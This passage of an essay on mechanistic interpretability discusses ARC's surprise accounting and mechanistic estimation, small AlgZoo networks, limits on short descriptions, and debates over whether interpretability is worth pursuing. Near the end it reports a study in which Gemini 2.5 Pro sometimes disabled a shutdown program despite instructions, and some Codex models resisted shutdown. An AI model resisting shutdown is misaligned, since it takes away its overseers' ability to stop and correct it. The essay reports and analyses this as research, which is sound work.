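4. Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. This costs 7 more bits. The second half is now exactly the negation of the first, so one of them is always true and no surprise remains. The total is 23 bits.

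We can check this example because its author built the circuit and knows why it works. He chose the first half at random and then built the second half to negate it. To guarantee TRUE, he had to get 7 gates, 15 connections and the final OR right. That makes 23 two-way choices, which matches the total surprise. ARC proposes this comparison as the general test of full understanding. The surprise should be no greater than the amount of selection that produced the behaviour.

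The third explanation contains most of the insight that leads to the fourth, but it improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit. This is a weakness of the method because ARC hopes eventually to find explanations automatically by gradient descent on total surprise, and a search for only quick improvements could easily miss such a step. The number of bits assigned to an observation is also somewhat arbitrary. Noticing the OR counts as one bit only if the alternative was an AND. If all 16 possible two-input gates had been equally likely, the same observation would have counted as four bits.

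### The adder's bill

The adder gives 12,769 correct answers, each of them one of 113 options. To someone who hasn't looked inside, the surprise is

12,769 × log₂(113) ≈ 87,000 bits

Saying that the network adds modulo 113 does not make its correct answers any less surprising. The rule identifies which answers are correct but gives no reason why the network should produce them. This differs from measures of compression, on which the rule scores very well as a description of the table of answers.

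The look-up table has the same 87,000 bits of surprise, and no explanation can reduce them, because somebody had to set each entry correctly. The surprise therefore matches the selection, so by ARC's test a person who has checked the entries understands the table fully. This agrees with the earlier conclusion that the table is easy to understand as a device. ARC likewise accepts a list of facts as a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised them, if no other explanation has a lower total.

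There should be a better explanation of the trained network than a list of its answers. Its training data contained only 3,830 of the answers, or about 26,000 bits of information. The network also got the remaining answers right, another 61,000 bits, which would be very unlikely if it had only memorized a list.

The account in terms of sines and cosines removes most of that coincidence, but leaves some unexplained. The choice of five frequencies out of 56 accounts for only 22 bits of what remains. The weights account for much more. The first layer has 14,464 of them, one for each pairing of 113 numbers with 128 activations, while six frequencies of waves would need only 1,536 numbers to describe. The account therefore relies on nearly 13,000 other quantities being close to zero. If each is within an eighth of the size one would otherwise expect, it adds three bits, for a total of about 39,000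 bits in this layer alone. This estimate is crude and probably too high, since training pushed all the weights towards zero. But it shows that an elegant formula can leave a lot unexplained, and that explaining why the weights take such a simple form would reduce the amount left out.

### Estimates from the weights

ARC has since concentrated on a third measure, which is easier to test. Suppose a network has too many possible inputs to check and we want to estimate its average output, such as how often it is right. The usual method is to run it on N random inputs and take the mean, which has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network's list of parameters, that would let a program estimate the average at least as accurately with the same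 amount of computing. The program has to work deductively from the network's structure.

Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. In one of ARC's examples, a network's output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knew from the network's structure that the conditions are independent could estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the combined probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

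ARC requires the estimate to be deductive, or "mechanistic", which rules out generalizing from samples. Suppose a rough analysis of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Someone using samples would conclude that it probably always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimate would count only those 100 inputs as 1 and leave the rest at 0, because nobody has found a reason why the others should behave the same way. ARC deliberately discards this good evidence because it wants the estimate to rest on why the network behaves as it does.

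ARC noted that the first version of the conjecture had a loophole, because the explanation could just state the average. The corrected version splits the input into two parts and requires an average over the second part for a randomly chosen value of the first. For the adder, this could mean estimating how often it is right when the first number is 58, without knowing in advance that 58 would be chosen. For a large network, the first part can take far too many values for an explanation to list the average for each.

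However, nobody has to be able to follow the explanation. ARC expects that it may be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people, and that a program will read it. Under most philosophical accounts of understanding, this is not understanding, because nobody grasps anything. It is closer to what Erasmus and colleagues describe, an explanation that exists whether or not anybody understands it. ARC aims to verify that networks are safe, and a program's estimate might be enough for that.

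The best results so far are for networks that have not been trained. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates the average output of networks with random weights without running them, by calculating how averages, variances and correlations change from one layer to the next. With four hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also gave useful estimates for events 100 times too rare for sampling to detect with a similar amount of computation. The method gets worse as networks get deeper, and it relies on the weights being random. Training creates relations among many units at once, which these statistics would leave out. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports success on several other random problems, including random logical formulas.

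Trained networks are harder. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by Jacob Hilton of ARC, describes experiments on language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals outperformed plain sampling but did worse than more sophisticated methods that used only inputs and outputs.

A public contest that ARC launched in June 2026 shows why a good estimate is not always a sign of understanding. Entrants had to estimate the average output of random networks within a computing budget. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, August 2026) describes an entry that scored 4.2 times better than the random-sampling reference. It ran every network on the same fixed, very evenly spaced set of inputs. This is clever mathematics, but it involves no account of any particular network. Under its *Algorithmic contribution prize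 guidelines*, ARC offers separate prizes for methods that improve understanding and is less interested in entries that depend on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code. So far, human judges decide whether an estimate counts as mechanistic.

### AlgZoo

In January 2026 ARC released a set of small trained networks, which have between 8 and 1,408 parameters according to its *AlgZoo*. The largest network that ARC believed it had "more-or-less" fully understood had 32 parameters. It had not managed to fully understand even the next largest it had studied seriously, which had 432.

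The set contains four families of networks, each for a different task. ARC has spent by far the longest on the family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, and the networks with 32 and 432 parameters both belong to it. Networks in this family are recurrent, meaning that they read one number at a time and update a small set of ReLU units after each. If h is the list of activations and x the next number, the update is

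h ← max(0, Wh + wx)

where W and w contain weights. After the last number, a final set of weights turns h into a score for each position.

The smallest of the three that ARC describes in detail has two units, reads two numbers and has 10 parameters. With only two numbers, the second-largest is just the smaller one. ARC worked out an ideal version by hand, in which the two units end up holding

h₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

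h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The score for the first position is h₁ − h₂, and the score for the second is h₂ − h₁. For 3 and 5, the units hold 2 and 0, so the first position gets the higher score, which is correct. The trained network does nearly the same thing, but its weights are slightly different, and it makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 inputs.

ARC could explain that error rate. The plane of possible inputs divides into six regions, and in each one the difference between the two scores is a weighted difference of the two numbers. In four regions, all that matters is which weight is larger. In the other two, the weights have to be almost equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,000. From this, ARC calculated an error rate very close to the measured one, using a few operations instead of tens of thousands of samples. The explanation took about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of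 the parameters, 4 for the four easy regions and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of selection that training applied, so it counts the network as fully understood.

The 32-parameter network has four units, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. For this network, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. The number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length, so checking them one by one becomes impractical for longer sequences.

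The 432-parameter network has 16 units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found what five of its units do. Unit 2 approximately holds the largest number before the latest one, counting from zero. Unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that, and unit 7 the amount by which the latest number falls short of it. For a sequence that begins 3, 8, 5, ARC's approximate weights give these values:

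| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 |

Units 1 and 6 do something similar but skip one of the recent numbers. This is useful because the second-largest number is the largest one left when the largest is removed. By extending the idea, ARC designed a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, though it needs 22 units.

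ARC could not match the other 11 units to parts of the handmade network, and most of them have strong connections to many other units. The descriptions of the first five are also approximate, and ARC did not work out how the errors build up over ten steps. So it could not use what it knew to estimate the network's accuracy. It has set an open challenge to estimate the accuracy from the weights, on average over slightly altered copies of the network, as well as sampling does with the same amount of computing. ARC would consider success a major breakthrough, even though the network has fewer parameters than a page of text has letters.

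One reader found that a formula using the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared closely fits the values of four units (R² = 0.992), but it describes only part of how the weights produce those values. Another reader, Martin Keane, sorted most of the units into groups that he calls comparators, wave neurons and bridge neurons. If the largest number comes before the second-largest, the comparators switch off in a different pattern for each distance between the two, so the pattern carries information about position. If the largest comes after the second-largest, it switches all the comparators off. The rest of the calculation is linear once one knows which units are active at each step, and Keane used this to analyse how the network treats the two orders differently.

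Keane's work is real progress because it covers the units that ARC found most difficult. But he found his patterns by watching the network run, whereas ARC's challenge calls for deriving the network's accuracy from its weights. He also wrote that there was more to the picture than he understood. A later software package, *candle-mi 0.1.8*, helps researchers compare estimates of accuracy with the networks' actual accuracy, but somebody still has to supply the explanation.

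### Are the standards too strict?

One might object that no science could meet these standards. Oceanographers understand tides, although they must fit each harbour's response to past records. Biologists understand much about cells, though they cannot calculate a cell's behaviour from its molecules. If a network of 432 parameters does not count as understood even though people can say what many of its units do, perhaps the definition is at fault.

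The objection is convincing against requiring proof, but less so against requiring estimates based on a system's structure. Physicists cannot prove from the motions of individual molecules that a gas will spread across a room, and ARC uses this example to argue that requiring proof is too strict. But physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas by assuming that its molecules move independently, which takes far less computation than simulating each one. This is close to the kind of explanation ARC wants, and physicists have used it in some areas since the 19th century. Interpretability researchers also have much better access to their networks than biologists have to cells, so it is reasonable to expect more from them.

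The measures also don't have to be used as pass-or-fail tests. The cubic proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy rather than 99.92%, and the gap is definite information about how much the proof leaves out.

Defenders of strict standards can reply that wrong accounts easily meet weaker standards. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared candidate circuits of the same size and found that common faithfulness scores are sometimes higher for a circuit that performs the task worse. The paper adds that frequent errors of this kind do not always mean large losses, since the misranked circuits may be nearly tied. The more worrying evidence is from Sutter and colleagues, who matched an algorithm perfectly to networks that had never been trained. Such a wrong account would be of little use for estimating accuracy from the weights. A false account can also pass causal scrubbing if it is vague enough.

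The reply is right about false accounts, but strict measures also give little or no credit to true accounts that are incomplete. ARC's findings about units 2 and 4 appear to be correct, and someone who knows them can predict what will happen to unit 7 if unit 2 is set to zero. Yet these findings add nothing to the score until somebody connects them to the network's accuracy. A bad score can therefore mean that an explanation is wrong or merely unfinished, and intervening on individual units is a better way to find out which. But interventions on units 2 and 4 would not show how often the 11 poorly understood units override them, and a person who has to rely on the network's answers needs to know that too.

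## Whether a short account exists

ARC has not managed to fully explain a network of 432 parameters. Either nobody has found the right account yet, or no short one exists. The mathematician John von Neumann raised the second possibility in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, when he conjectured that a complicated enough machine may be simpler than any description of what it does.

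### Describing a triangle

In the second of five lectures in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (posthumous, 1966, pp. 46–48), von Neumann started from McCulloch and Pitts's result that a network of very simple artificial neurons can do anything a person can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. The result makes networks less mysterious as long as the descriptions are short, but von Neumann doubted that they always are.

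Von Neumann's example was recognising a triangle. A triangle is easily described as three lines arranged in a certain way, but people also see one when the sides are curved, when only the corners are marked, or when the inside is shaded and the outside is not. Each new case makes the description longer. Triangles are a tiny fraction of the shapes people can recognise, which are themselves a tiny fraction of the likenesses they can see. What somebody sees in an inkblot, for example, depends on their whole personality and history. Von Neumann estimated that about a fifth of the brain, some two billion neurons, only organises what people see. He saw no reason to assume that any description of what makes two things look alike is simpler than a description of those neurons.

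Von Neumann tried to support the conjecture with a theorem by Kurt Gödel, though he admitted that he was twisting it a little. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures from a poor typescript of a lost recording, could not work out which theorem he meant and wrote to Gödel. Gödel guessed that it was his result that no language of a certain kind can define truth for its own sentences, so a complete description of the language needs more abstract terms than the language has. But he pointed out that this does not imply that the description needs more symbols, and that it might well be shorter than what it describes.

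Gödel thought that Turing's universal machine, which can imitate any other machine given the right instructions, was a clearer illustration. No procedure can predict what it will do for every set of instructions. A complete description of its behaviour would therefore have to be an infinite list of cases, although the machine has a finite number of parts.

If a trained network's inputs have a maximum length, it accepts only finitely many of them and produces each output after a fixed number of steps, so in principle somebody could list everything it does. Gödel's case is infinite, so it supports the conjecture about networks only by analogy.

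### The shortest program

The conjecture is hard to assess without a definition of "description". In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at one. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

K(x) = the length of the shortest program that outputs x

Here x can be any string of symbols, such as a table of answers or a file of parameters. The choice of programming language makes little difference for long strings, because a program can begin with a translator from another language, which adds the same fixed length whatever x is.

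Most strings have no short program. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have such a program.

Under this definition, a network's parameter file and a standard program for running it together count as a description of the network's behaviour, because they form a program that produces it. The shortest description can therefore be longer than the network by at most the length of the standard program. Von Neumann's conjecture can still be true if a description has to be in words, or has to state what the machine does without imitating it. If any program counts, the open question is how much shorter than the network a description can be.

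The trained adder's parameter file takes up about 7.3 million bits, but a program of 58 characters, or fewer than 500 bits, can print the whole table of sums. A large number of parameters is therefore no evidence that a network's behaviour is complex.

The adder also shows that a short program may explain nothing. Its parameter file can be produced by the training program, which needs only a few hundred lines apart from the standard software it uses. The starting weights and the choice of training pairs normally come from a random-number generator, whose output depends entirely on one starting number, the seed. Anyone who reran the program with the same seed, on the same kind of computer, should get the same 227,000 parameters. Yet Nanda and colleagues had this program before they knew how the network adds. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a program that needs 40,000 rounds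 of training counts as no worse than an equally short one that finishes at once, but a person needs a description from which she can work things out quickly.

No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose K is above a million bits. But this second program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string's K would be below a million bits, which is a contradiction. So while producing a short account of a particular network proves that one exists, failing to find one doesn't prove the opposite, and anyone who doubts that there is one has to rely on general arguments.

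The length of an account also depends on how much error it may contain. The account of the adder in terms of waves is short partly because it treats nearly 13,000 small quantities in the first layer as zero, and an exact account would have to list them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that there is only "interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". They add that someone must also choose how to measure precision, and that the right choice depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to guarantee safety needs more detail than someone who wants to steer the network roughly.

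### A complicated world

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argues from the history of artificial intelligence that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". Researchers in computer chess built in human knowledge of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and of the human vocal tract. Each time, human knowledge helped for a while, but methods that could use more computing power then overtook it. Sutton concludes that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, and should build in only methods that can discover such things.

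Sutton's advice is about how to build AI systems, and the history supports it fairly well. But it is weak evidence about what a system contains after training. Nobody built circles into the adder, yet it came to use them, and the rotation of a circle is one of the simplest symmetries. So a network can discover the kind of simple idea that Sutton would leave out of the design, and researchers can find it afterwards. Sutton also notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which builds in a simple idea about space by applying the same weights at every place in an image.

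Sutton expects complexity because, he argues, the outside world is endlessly complex. He is probably right about the facts a network learns. A network that can name the capital of every country has to store the names somehow, and no theory will replace the list. But the way a network stores and finds its facts may be much simpler than the facts themselves, just as a librarian can explain a library's catalogue in a few minutes even though no one could summarise everything in the library.

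The neuroscientists Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein give a different reason for pessimism. In their view, which they call direct fit, networks fit their data directly and do not work by simple rules. A small program can show how this might succeed. Suppose it stores 100 evenly spaced points from each of ten cycles of a sine wave and joins neighbouring points with straight lines. If h is the distance between points, its error is at most

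h² / 8 = (2π/100)² / 8 ≈ 0.0005

The program is accurate everywhere in that range, although no part of it corresponds to a sine or a circle. One full cycle past the last point, it is still extending its last straight line and gives about 6.3, where the right answer is 0. Anyone can understand that the program joins points, but the only way to learn the rest of its behaviour is to look at the points themselves.

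Some networks seem to behave like this, such as the versions of FourCastNet that were trained without strong cyclones and could not forecast the strongest ones. The adder does not. It receives each number as a separate symbol, so at the start of training 57 is no closer to 58 than to 3, and there are no neighbouring points to join. It had to arrange the numbers in circles before training on one pair could help it answer another. Those circles are the kind of simple structure that direct fit was supposed to do without, even if the adder then fits the data directly on them.

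### The cost of searching

Even if a network has a short account, finding it may take too long. Researchers often look for a sufficient circuit, a set of units that gives the same output as the whole network when all the others are removed. The adder's 512 ReLU units have about 10¹⁵⁴ subsets, too many to try them all. A clever method might avoid most of this work. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied whether any method could always do so.

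For many versions of the task, there is almost certainly no method that always finds a short account in reasonable time. One version is to decide whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size for a single input. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this is NP-complete, so a method that always solved it in reasonable time would do the same for thousands of well-known problems, including many in scheduling and logic, for which nobody has found such a method in decades of trying. If the circuit has to work for every input, the task belongs to a class that computer scientists believe to be harder still. Keeping the network shallow doesn't help. Neither does accepting a circuit that is only close to the smallest, under any of the five definitions of "close" or "usually right" that Adolfi and colleagues considered. They obtained similar results for finding a small set of units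 whose removal changes the output. Their proofs cover networks made of layers of simple units, and transformers contain such networks as components.

Earlier results of this kind concerned models of brains. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves that even approximating the smallest set of neurons sufficient for a behaviour is hard. Adolfi and colleagues consider work on such abstract networks too general to guide the search for circuits in artificial neural networks.

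They also found an easy version of the problem, in which the circuit may contain useless units so long as the investigator knows one unit it can't do without. The investigator can remove units one at a time until the output changes. The units left just before the change form a sufficient circuit, and the last unit removed is indispensable to it. A network with 512 units needs at most 512 such steps, but hundreds of the remaining units may be useless.

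A widely used program for finding circuits, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, also tries components one at a time and removes each one whose removal hardly changes the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that such programs mostly find circuits of the easy kind, which would explain why the circuits are often larger than necessary and fail on new inputs. A circuit can be too large, for example, when it includes two units that always cancel each other out. Removing both makes no difference, but removing either one alone does, so a program that tries one unit at a time will keep both.

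These proofs are about the worst case, and a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy in most others. Training is an example. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest's 1992 theorem that it is NP-complete to determine whether a network with just two hidden units and one output unit has any weights that classify a given set of examples correctly. People nevertheless train networks with billions of parameters. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also say their results should not stop people from trying.

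A short account can exist even if it is hard to find. For example, if a 600-digit number is the product of two primes, those primes are a short account of where it comes from. Finding them can be practically impossible, but anyone who has them can check them with one multiplication. A proposed circuit for a single input is just as easy to check by running it. It is harder to check that a circuit works for every input, which is one reason researchers accept circuits that later fail.

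Circuit size is also a poor guide to how long an account must be. Simple wave formulas can replace 433 of the adder's 512 ReLU units, so this large circuit has a short account. By contrast, ARC's unexplained network has only 16 units. *Are we Making Interpretability Hard for Ourselves?*, a blog post, suggests that some components of a network may have no clean description, but that the function computed by the whole network may be simpler than people fear, because the network generalises so well. The ReLU layers that Yip and colleagues studied are an example, because one integral describes a whole layer even though its individual units mean little alone.

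### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the opposite view as a conjecture. They call a concept alien if a network's computation depends on it and people could never understand it, even with a good explanation. Concepts that people lack now but might learn don't count. The strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class". The weak principle holds only that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability will fail if even the weak principle is false.

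They don't argue that either principle is true, and they leave defining an explanatory complexity class to others. They do argue that networks contain structure to explain. The world has regularities, which is why an equation and a starting position can replace any number of observations of an ideal pendulum. Training data inherits these regularities, and a network can succeed on new data only by capturing some of them. Networks trained on randomised data can memorise it but never generalise.

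Ayonrinde and Jaburi strengthen this with Hilary Putnam's defense of science, which held that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. By the same reasoning, a network's success at predicting new cases would be a miracle if nothing inside it corresponded to the world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also apply the argument to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations in every layer, and interventions confirm what those activations represent, it is probably close to what the network does.

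The argument from generalisation does not establish that a model has a short account. According to *Evaluating Explanations*, models that generalise develop structures that "compress information about the world", but the models themselves may not be compressible. For example, Centaur's predictions would let someone store people's choices in about 0.17 fewer bits per choice than the psychologists' models would, which saves 1.7 million bits for 10 million choices. Centaur's own parameters take up more than a trillion bits. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Centaur because most of those parameters encode things other than how people choose, but it shows that an excellent predictor can be far longer than the data it compresses. A short account may still exist for part of what Centaur does, as researchers found for the choice between two products.

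The rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found are a problem for the second use of Putnam's argument, because if many explanations of one tiny network pass every interchange intervention, it is not a miracle that a particular one does.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare their principle to the universality of computers, an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. Any universal computer can imitate any other, so perhaps any mind above a certain level can understand any other mind of the same class. But von Neumann explained in his lecture that a universal machine can imitate a much more complicated one only if it receives correspondingly more elaborate instructions. If human minds are universal in this sense, a suitable explanation exists for every network, but it may be too long for anyone to read.

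The strong principle allows people as much time as they need, along with memory devices and other tools. Without limits on these, it risks being trivially true, because a person with enough paper could carry out every multiplication in any network. The principle is interesting only if it excludes this kind of step-by-step calculation, and its plausibility then depends on the limits chosen. The weak principle has a similar difficulty with "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the share of variation explained as a possible measure, but that share is a poor guide to how serious the gaps are.

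The principle is clearly true of the adder. For language models the question is open, and the answer may differ between abilities. There is more reason to expect a short account of how a model adds than of how it recognises irony, because people already have a short theory of addition.

### Explaining the training instead

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording propose that people should try to understand a network's architecture, objective and learning rule rather than its weights. All three can be described very briefly, as the adder's training program shows. But a language model's weights also depend on its training text, which usually takes up far more space than the parameters, so an account of how the weights were produced is short only if it leaves out the text.

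*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026) argues that people can find laws of training, and that the obstacle is complexity, not opacity, since researchers can record every weight and update. The proposed theory, "learning mechanics", would describe coarse statistics such as the average loss and make numerical predictions that experiments can refute. It would leave out most details, because a description that included them all would be as large as the system it describes. The paper likens learning mechanics to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

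A single weight can illustrate how such a theory works. Suppose the loss is ½λw², where λ measures how sharply the loss curves. The slope is λw, so one step of gradient descent with step size η gives

w ← w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

If η is 0.1 and λ is 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, and w shrinks towards the minimum. If λ is 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, and w grows without limit. The boundary is at λ = 2/η, which is 20 here. Real networks have many weights and a changing curvature, but experimenters have found that the sharpest curvature often rises to about 2/η and then stays near it when plain gradient descent uses all the data at once. The paper lists this effect, the edge of stability, among its simple empirical laws. The effect is a true and unexpected fact about networks with millions of weights, and it can be stated without describing any of the weights.

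Such theories can explain why networks trained in a certain way share a property, but they are less useful for explaining why those networks differ. A theory that mentions only the architecture, the objective and the learning rule describes all five of Nanda and colleagues' networks equally well, so it can't explain why one of them uses frequency 52 and another does not. Adding the seed would fix this in principle, but if the only way to get from the seed to the frequencies is to rerun the training, the theory adds nothing to the explanation. Work by He and colleagues partly avoids this problem by relating a unit's final frequency to its starting weights.

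| Question about the trained adder | What a theory of training can offer |
|---|---|
| Why did it generalise so late? | An answer: the pressure towards small weights slowly favours the general method |
| Would it have generalised from 15% of the pairs? | An answer: probably not within 40,000 rounds |
| Why does it use these five frequencies? | A partial answer, given the starting weights |
| What happens if somebody removes frequency 52? | No answer without the mechanism |
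| Which units carry frequency 14? | No answer without looking at the weights |

A theory of training might establish that networks tend to exploit any mark that a hospital's scanner leaves on its images, but somebody would still have to test a particular network to find out whether it does so. Similarly, natural selection explains why animals have eyes, but an eye surgeon needs to know where the parts of a particular patient's eye are.

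The two kinds of work can help each other. The paper's goal is for learning mechanics to eventually cover hidden representations and final weights, which would show interpretability researchers what to look for. The paper also predicts that the theory will break down for many small or specially designed networks. Researchers have their best mechanistic accounts of these networks, so for now it may be hard to compare the two kinds of explanation on the same network.

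### Accounts that only a machine can hold

Suppose a correct account of a large network's mechanism exists but is a million pages long. Another AI system could store the account and use it to answer questions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry about such a future, in which the world is built on knowledge that no human has.

A person who relied on the system could ask what will happen if somebody changes a certain unit, then make the change and check the answer. But she would believe the next answer because of the system's track record, as with an oracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with believing a claim because of the content of the explanation. She would be like Strevens's student, who trusts his teacher about an argument he can't follow. She would also depend on a second system that may be as opaque as the first.

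Whether the system would understand the network depends on what counts as understanding. If understanding is an ability, a system that could predict, repair and rebuild the network would have it. If understanding requires grasping an explanation, we would first need to know whether a machine can grasp anything. Either way, a person would not understand the network just because the system did, as a patient doesn't understand a disease just because the doctor does.

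She could understand more if the system answered questions about single parts with explanations she could follow. If she asked why the network refused one loan, the system might name three features of the application and the units that combine them, and she could test this with an intervention. Von Neumann similarly observed of the nervous system that people can describe every part of certain activities and still be "flabbergasted by the totality". Engineers are in this position with a large aircraft. No single person knows it in full detail, but each part has someone who understands it, and others understand how the parts fit together.

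A network may not divide up so neatly. If an output depends on thousands of small contributions that mostly cancel, even a question about that one output has no short answer. The system could give only a simplification, and the person would have to know how much it leaves out. Another possibility is to teach people concepts that machines use and humans lack, and Ayonrinde has proposed methods for doing this. If these work, people will be able to follow some accounts that only a machine can handle today, but teaching would not help with an account that is too long.

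## Whether to seek an analytical account of a system that works

Looking for an analytical account of a large network takes years of skilled work and may fail, so one can reasonably ask whether the search is worthwhile when the network already does its job. Philosophers writing about medicine have argued that people can often rely on such a system without an account, and some AI researchers think the effort would do more good elsewhere.

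### Relying on a track record

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain. Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, uses cases like this to argue that medicine has never required an explanation for every treatment that works. Theories about the body are incomplete and often wrong, so doctors do better to trust a treatment that has passed careful trials than one supported only by a plausible theory. London would treat a diagnostic network the same way and limit it to tasks on which it has been tested.

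Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) make a more general argument in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*

1. A person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives correct results most of the time.
2. People can establish that a process is reliable without following its steps. They can check it against known cases, vary the conditions, consult experts and look at its record.
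3. So a person can be justified in believing a network's result without understanding the network.

They add that explaining one algorithm with another leaves the problem of trust unsolved, since people then need a reason to trust the second. They also hold that acting on a diagnosis raises moral questions that reliability does not resolve.

The argument works well for the trained adder. It accepts only 12,769 pairs and gets them all right, so anyone who needs a sum modulo 113 can rely on it without having heard of its sines and cosines. Most networks accept far too many inputs for this, and people have to judge them from a sample. If a system fails with probability p on each use, the chance that n tests reveal no failure is

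(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a system has a small probability p of failing on each use, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is about e^(-pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So 3,000 tests without a failure are good evidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses, but it takes 3 million to show that it fails less than once in a million. A chatbot that fails once in a million answers will fail about a thousand times in a billion answers.

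The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of later uses, which is the weakest part of the second premise. The versions of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones did well on ordinary weather, and the model that assigned a low risk of death to pneumonia patients with asthma did well on past patients. In both cases, someone who knew what the model relied on could have foreseen where it would fail.

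Aspirin's later history shows that knowing how a drug works can help chemists design new ones but does not replace trials. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane found that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, some of which contribute to pain while others protect the stomach. Chemists eventually used this knowledge to design painkillers that spare the stomach, which they could not have learned to do from experience with aspirin alone. The maker of one of these, rofecoxib, withdrew it in 2004 after a clinical trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks.

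### Reaching the same ends by other means

Even where a record is not enough, people may not need an account of the network. Maya Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that people usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. They can often pursue that purpose directly. To find out whether a network discriminates, for example, they can compare its decisions across groups and examine its training data. Krishnan concludes that people who call for interpretability treat the lack of it as the problem, when interpretability is one possible solution to other problems.

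*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a case that supports her. The researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solve a series of maths problems in a computer terminal, with instructions warning that it would be shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when the instructions asked it not to resist, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers investigated without looking inside the network. They read the reasoning that the model wrote out before acting, which suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the instructions to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

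This settled how to word the instructions, but it is weaker evidence about the cause, because a confused model and a model that tended to finish its task unless firmly told to stop would both have complied with the new wording. The researchers also mention a follow-up in which some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the new wording.

Krishnan's argument is most convincing when people know which fault they are looking for. An auditor who suspects that a bank treats women unfairly can compare its decisions for women and men. But few auditors would think to check whether a network uses the mark a hospital's scanner leaves on its images unless they already had some reason to suspect it. Substitutes for an analytical account also don't help a neuroscientist who wants to learn from a network how neurons control an arm.

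### Little return on the effort

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) object to seeking an analytical account of neural networks. They argue that networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of weakly connected parts, and that scientists rarely explain such systems from the smallest parts upwards. Meteorologists, for example, do not trace every molecule of air. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person could keep in mind might fill less than a kilobyte. If such a short explanation existed, they say, the model could probably have been far smaller. They also expect any short explanation to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

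Their other evidence is the field's record. They describe a series of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed:

| Method | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Pictures of what makes a unit in an image network respond | Many units respond to several unrelated things |
| Maps of the parts of an image that matter to the network | The maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values |
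| Sentences that strongly activate one unit of BERT | The pattern vanished with a different set of sentences |
| A circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters | It took months to find, and worked less well after a slight change in the format of the task |
| Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into simpler parts | They did worse than a simple method at detecting harmful requests |

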